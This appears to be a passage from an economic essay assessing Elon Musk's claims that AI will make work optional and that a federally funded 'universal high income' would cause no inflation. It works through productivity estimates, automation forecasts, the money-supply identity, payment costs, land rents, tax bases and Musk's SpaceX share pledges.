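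Such demand wouldn't have to be large. Suppose machines made the economy ten times bigger and people spent only 5% of their income on services from other people. Those workers would earn half of today's national income. Workers now earn about two-thirds of it, according to the figure Korinek and Suh use, so average pay would fall by only a quarter even though the labour share had dropped to 5%. But the customers would mostly be people who own capital, and everyone else's living would depend on those owners' tastes.

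A government could also protect wages by slowing automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, this reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces only a small fraction of what it could have. Preserving jobs this way would therefore mean giving up the abundance that Musk promises.

### Small productivity estimates

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, is the best-known sceptic about the speed of change. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by only 0.66% over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the calculation:

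20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% ≈ 0.66%

The formula multiplies four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI, the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value those tasks produce. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% and got 6.8%, ten times the earlier estimate. In 2026 Korinek and four co-authors used a similar method and got estimates from 0.7% to 13.4% by 2030.

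The formula can't describe the world Musk has in mind, because it measures a one-off saving on existing tasks and leaves out faster research and the building of ever more machines. Even if AI could profitably do every task, the formula would give a gain of only 23% using Aghion and Bunel's other two numbers.

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports it as about 0.55% over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks in the near term. Acemoglu told him that huge gains would require "something close to AGI", which he doesn't expect soon. So he and Musk disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

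On that point, the 2024 inputs look dated because they predate today's AI agents. Acemoglu's argument that adoption will be slow has held up better. 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese version of an essay he published in July, compares AI with electricity, which took decades to spread through the economy.

### Bottlenecks

A large gain on one task can lead to a much smaller gain in output, as it has in programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, using the public work and AI-use records of more than 100,000 developers. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer, and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and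 software releases by 30%.

Suppose writing code takes 36 of the 100 hours needed for a release, and people spend the other 64 deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes writing the code 2.8 times as fast, the release takes 77 hours, and a team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. If AI wrote the code instantly, output would rise by only 56%.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean extra AI effort is useless without more human effort to match it, so 0.25 means the two depend heavily on each other. The researchers also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use. People have limited time to spend on apps, even when programmers make more of them.

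Bottlenecks delay full automation but don't rule it out. They help wages while they last, because code reviewers become more valuable as code gets cheaper to produce. If agents learn to review, test and release software reliably, much of this bottleneck will disappear.

### Forecasts of full automation

In 2025, Musk predicted that work would become optional between 2035 and 2045. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). This means he thinks a later date is as likely as an earlier one. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, when ChatGPT was about two years old, he thought the full automation of remote work alone was about 30 years away.

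Erdil was the more cautious guest in the November 2026 debate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, expects superintelligence in 2027. Two weeks before the debate, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Musk's date of 2036 for AI that does everything better than people falls between these forecasts and Erdil's.

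But expert-level AI may arrive well before machines can do all physical work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a demanding test: whether AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks AI systems are close to passing it, while Lee thinks they might never pass.

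Economists expect much less disruption, at least by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group predicted US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in official and private forecasts, and only a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work. If AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of about 4%, far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's scenario. The survey closed in February 2026, before the advances that changed Patel's mind.

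Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. This forecast will be easier to check than his longer-term ones.

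## Could governments pay everyone a high income without inflation?

On 17 April 2026 Musk posted that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He added that there would be no inflation, because AI and robots would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply" (the cash and bank deposits that people can spend). Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* quotes the post in full and argues against it.

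Musk had already made the same case in a video clip that spread that day. He said, "We're basically just issuing money to people," and predicted that prices would fall, according to Qoshe's *Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income And Deflation*. In June, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis posted a clip, apparently from the same conversation, in which Musk adds that AI and robots will "run out of things to do for humans", as Rogelberg reports.

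Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* found no dollar figure and no funding plan in Musk's statements about universal high income. He hasn't said whether children or immigrants would qualify, or what would happen in countries with no AI industry. He has named one source of money. IBTimes UK's *Why Trillionaire Elon Musk Believes Only Bitcoin Can Survive* reports that he wants governments to tax successful companies and return the money to citizens. But a tax moves money that already exists, so his argument about the money supply matters only if the government creates the money instead.

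### Money and prices

Economists connect money and prices with an identity:

M × V = P × Y

M is the money supply and V is its velocity, the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar on newly produced goods and services. P is the average price and Y is the quantity of output. Both sides of MV = PY equal total spending on output, so the equation is true by definition. In 2025, US output (GDP) was worth about $31 trillion and the money supply was about $22.4 trillion, so V was about 1.4.

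In the clip, Musk describes deflation as a ratio of output to money, which leaves out V, the rate at which money is spent. If V stays constant, he is right that prices fall when output grows faster than money. But V can change a lot, so new money can take a year or more to raise prices. In 2020 the US money supply grew by about a quarter while people saved much of their pandemic relief, so V dropped and prices rose little. Then people spent more, supply problems and an energy shock pushed prices up further, and inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022.

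*The Money Doctor who has slayed inflation for 50 years* (Tully, 2023) describes the career of Steve Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins University. Hanke, too, explains inflation by comparing the growth of money with the growth of output. By that approach, Musk is partly right about the mechanism. But Hanke is sceptical about the output. Fortune (2026) reports that he said in April 2026 that AI "didn't deliver" its promised boom. For now, AI may even be raising prices slightly. The same article cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that electricity costs, which data centres are pushing up, will add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to US inflation over the next couple of years.

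Musk's case is stronger if prices start to fall. Falling prices encourage people to put off purchases and make debts harder to repay, and economists have discussed sending everyone newly created money as a remedy since Milton Friedman imagined dropping it from a helicopter in 1969. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* quotes another April post, in which Musk wrote that if output rises, "you must issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation". Disinflation means that prices rise more slowly, and most economists expect AI to cause that rather than deflation, an actual fall in prices. But Fortune (2025) reported that in late 2025 Musk guessed that output would outgrow the money supply within three years, by the end of 2028, and that deflation might follow.

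### What $60,000 each would cost

If the US government paid each of the country's roughly 270 million adults $60,000 a year, about what a typical full-time worker earns, it would spend $16.2 trillion a year. That is 52% of GDP, 72% of the money supply, and more than twice the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spent in 2025.

Growth would make the payments easier to afford. They would fall to a fifth of GDP once output reached $81 trillion at today's prices, 2.6 times its 2025 level. That is still a larger share than all federal taxes now raise. Reaching that output in 10 years would take growth of 10.1% a year, and reaching it in 20 would take 4.9%. The US economy has recently grown by 2 to 3% a year.

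Musk expects far more growth. According to a translated report by the financial site Longport, he called tenfold growth in ten years "a fairly safe prediction", or about 26% a year.

| Growth per year | Basis for the figure | Years until $60,000 each costs a fifth of GDP | New money per adult in the first year without inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | 39 | $2,100 |
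| 4% | Experts in that survey, if AI surpasses people at many tasks | 24 | $3,300 |
| 4.9% | Needed to reach a fifth of GDP in 20 years | 20 | $4,100 |
| 10.1% | Needed to reach a fifth of GDP in 10 years | 10 | $8,400 |
| 18% | Long-run growth in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario | 6 | $14,900 |
| 26% | Musk's tenfold growth in ten years | 4 | $21,500 |

The last column follows from the identity. If V is constant, the money supply can grow as fast as output without raising prices, so growth of 2.5% allows $560 billion of new money. The government could give each adult about $2,100 of it, but only if banks created no new money through lending. Even at Musk's growth rate, newly printed money could cover only about a third of a $60,000 income in the first year.

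If the government printed the whole amount anyway and output grew by 26% a year from the start, the money supply would grow by 72% in the first year and prices would rise by about 37%. Prices would peak in the third year at nearly 60% above their starting level, when a $60,000 cheque would buy what $38,000 buys today. Output would then catch up, and by the ninth year prices would be lower than at the start. So Musk could be right about 2036 but badly wrong about the years before it, which the cheques are meant to cover.

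Sanjeev Sanyal, a former principal economic adviser at India's finance ministry, replied to the April post that a universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*. Business Today reports that he accused Musk of the lump-of-labour fallacy, which assumes the amount of work is fixed, and of wrongly assuming that the range of things people want is fixed too. By that logic, he argued, the modern economy should have no jobs and no inflation, because it has already surpassed anything a rich person could imagine in 1800.

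That is a good answer to the idea that people will run out of things to want, but it is weaker on inflation. Inflation has persisted because the money supply kept growing faster than output, and governments and central banks have some control over that. American prices fell for much of the late nineteenth century while the economy grew quickly. Sanyal's warning about bankruptcy also depends on growth. He is right that $60,000 each is out of reach at today's output, although a government that borrows in its own currency would be more likely to cause high inflation than to default. If the economy grew tenfold, the same payments would take about 5% of GDP, roughly what the United States now spends on Social Security, its public pension scheme.

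### Land and houses

P in the identity is an average, so it can stay flat while the things people most need become more expensive. Suppose households spend a third of their money on rent and two-thirds on everything else. If rents double and all other prices halve, measured inflation is zero, but a tenant whose income hasn't changed has to pay twice as much rent.

In *What Would Henry George Say?* (2026), Ibrahima Dramé accepts that Musk's argument may work for goods whose supply can expand with demand, but says it fails for land. Pratyush Rai, who runs the software company Merlin AI, makes a similar point in a post that Fox Business quotes: if everyone gets a high income, "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle".

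Robots could build more flats, and taller ones, so housing is less fixed than land, but only so many flats can fit beside a particular park. Who gets those depends on how much each bidder has compared with the others. If the economy grew tenfold, output per adult would be about $1.15 million a year, and someone living on $60,000 would be poor by comparison, though better fed and equipped than most people today. A payment that was high in 2026 would have to grow with the economy to stay high relative to other incomes, so it would never fall to a small share of GDP.

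The economist Henry George, whom Dramé cites, proposed in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that the public collect the rise in land values and pay it to citizens as a dividend. If government cheques push up rents, part of the increase then goes back to the tenants who pay it. The idea is unusually well suited to the world Musk predicts, because a land tax can't discourage anyone from producing land.

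### Musk's warnings about the national debt

In February 2026 Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that the United States was "1,000% going to go bankrupt" without AI and robots. The debt was $38.5 trillion and annual interest was about $1 trillion, according to *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is '1,000% going to go bankrupt'* (Ma, 2026). When asked on the programme why he had pushed for deep spending cuts while leading the Department of Government Efficiency if technology was going to fix the debt, Musk said he was worried about waste and fraud, and wanted to buy time until AI and robots could raise growth. He had set out to cut $2 trillion from the federal budget but failed, according to *Will AI Make Us Wonderfully Prosperous?* (Tucker, 2026).

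Musk could consistently oppose waste today and favour generous payments once the country is much richer, but he wants the cheques during the transition, to deal with unemployment before all the growth has arrived. At $60,000 each, they would cost eight times what he hoped to save through cuts, or half of GDP. A government that needs those savings to stay solvent until the robots arrive couldn't afford the cheques.

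Musk's forecast of deflation creates a problem for his debt forecast that he hasn't addressed. The debt is a fixed number of dollars, so its burden depends on GDP in dollars, which is P × Y. If M and V don't change, P × Y doesn't change either, however much the machines produce. Output could double and prices halve, and the debt would still be about 124% of GDP. Growth would then lower that ratio only if the money supply grew too. Musk also expects interest rates to fall to zero, which would gradually cut the interest bill as the government replaced old loans with new ones, but it would still owe the money. Modest cheques from newly created money would help by raising GDP in dollars, so they fit his debt forecast better than his deflation forecast does.

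### What to tax when wages shrink

Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has argued for a basic income for decades, supports the universal high income Musk describes, which he considers just a generous basic income with a new name, but disagrees about how to pay for it. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he calls Musk's forecast that the payments won't cause inflation possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". He argues that if poorer people have more to spend, the government will eventually have to make richer people spend less, and that a well-designed tax is the best way to do so.

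Widerquist reports that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from over 9% half a century ago. This estimate is far below 52% partly because the payment is smaller and partly because it counts net cost. If the government sends someone $15,000 and raises that person's taxes by $15,000, a gross total includes the payment, but a net total does not, because nobody is better or worse off.

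The tax rate matters as well as the net cost. Americans' personal income is about $26 trillion, so a flat tax to fund $60,000 for every adult would have to take 62% of it, on top of existing taxes. Someone who earns $40,000 would gain $35,200, someone who earns $200,000 would lose $64,000, and someone who earns about $96,000 would break even. Many people would work less if they kept so little of each extra dollar, and the tax would then raise less than planned. If personal income were ten times as high, the same payment would require a tax of about 6%.

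Musk's preferred tax, on successful companies, has a narrower base. US corporate profits are about $4 trillion a year, so even a 100% tax would pay for only a quarter of the cheques. If machines replace workers, profits should grow, but taxes on work should raise less. More than four-fifths of federal revenue now comes from personal income and payroll taxes, and most of that is tax on wages.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood divide the shift to an AI economy into two stages. They favour taxing consumption in the first stage, when AI is replacing workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Such taxes reach the owners of capital when they spend. Later, AI systems might use much of the output to build more computers and power plants. Taxes on human consumption would then miss a growing part of the economy, and the government would have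 to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to fishing, where a heavy catch now leaves fewer fish to breed, so the best tax rate depends on how patient people are. People who need a high income immediately would tax heavily and have less to share later.

All of this assumes the government has AI companies, data centres or rich consumers to tax. A country that imports its AI has much less to tax. If it printed money for its citizens and they spent it on foreign services, its currency would fall and imports would cost more. US federal cheques would go only to Americans, and paying $60,000 to every adult on Earth would cost about three times the world's current GDP.

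### Would people stop working?

Reason accepts that AI will push prices down but objects to sending everyone cheques. It argues that AI won't cause mass unemployment but that a universal income would, because people who receive unconditional cash work less and would stay at home just when they needed to find new kinds of work.

One of the largest American trials supports a mild version of this. OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 similar people $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that the larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour force by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients earned about $1,500 a year less than the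 comparison group, or 12 cents for every dollar they received. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

The effect is real, but most recipients kept working. Multiplying the effect by five wouldn't reliably predict what $60,000 a year would do, because few people can live on $12,000, and anyone who knows the money will stop after three years has good reason to keep a job. A permanent income equal to a full-time wage would remove both reasons to keep working. The trial also couldn't measure what happens when a whole country receives the money, since 1,000 people are too few to change wages, rents or taxes.

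People working less is a problem only if machines can't do the work instead. If machines can do every job, a nurse can quit without reducing the economy's output, and that freedom to quit is what Musk means by optional work. If they can't, hospitals lose staff, output falls while spending rises, and prices go up. Reason's objection is therefore strongest if the cheques start before machines can replace the workers who quit.

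### Who would own the machines?

Vinod Khosla says abundance will matter only if politics permits it, and his concern is who gets the output. Lichtenberg describes a 2024 essay in which Khosla warned that "a small elite" could thrive while everyone else faced economic instability, and that falling prices could deepen inequality as easily as reduce it. The economist Ioana Marinescu similarly told Fortune that people who have gained from AI may ask why they should pay for other people's problems. That is a reason to agree on the taxes early, before anyone knows who will gain.

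Another approach is to give the public a stake in the companies. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal, which OpenAI and the Trump administration have discussed, for AI companies to donate shares to a public fund that could pay citizens directly. Industry sources estimated the stake at 1 to 5%. If the companies were worth $10 trillion and the fund held 5% and paid out 4% a year, each American adult would get about $74 a year. Musk opposes government stakes but has since come to support private ones.

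On 27 July 2026, days after Musk said that money wouldn't matter in 2036, Daron Acemoglu invited him to prove he believed it by pledging to give his fortune of about $1 trillion to charity by then. Musk replied, "I am actually going to do something along these lines!" His record gives some grounds for doubt, since three-quarters of his giving in 2024 went to a Texas non-profit led by one of his top aides (Lake, 2026, *A Nobel economist challenged Elon Musk to donate his entire $1T fortune*). The pledge would be a good test of his sincerity, but $1 trillion would fund the $60,000 UHI payments for only about 23 days.

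Musk promised on 19 October to give every American child one share in SpaceX. At about $150 a share, the gift was worth $10.8 billion, or about 1% of his holding in the company, according to *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026). He wrote that month that giving shares, "which are stakes in the future economy," directly to people "is the way", as he had said of cheques in April.

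On 25 November, Musk doubled his promise to two shares, one from SpaceX and one from himself. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* that the share price had fallen about 13% since October. Two shares were therefore worth about $255. The shares go into Trump Accounts, tax-advantaged investment accounts for children, and families generally can't sell them for up to five years. SpaceX will issue new shares for its half, diluting existing shareholders by about 0.5%, according to Lin (2026) in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*. Musk would still control about 82% of the votes. He has also promised another share every year but hasn't explained how that would work.

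On 6 December Musk wrote that he hoped to distribute the first shares "within a week or so". His own matching shares will come no earlier than June 2027, when he becomes free to transfer his stock. The News International's *Elon Musk promises free SpaceX shares for children through Trump Accounts* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows how many of the nearly 70 million accounts qualify.

Shares address one problem with a world without jobs, because their owners gain when income moves from workers to capital. But two shares for every child amount to about 1% of SpaceX, and adults get nothing. A person would need about $1.5 million in investments to draw $60,000 a year at a 4% return. Providing that much to every American adult would take $405 trillion, more than twice the current wealth of all US households.
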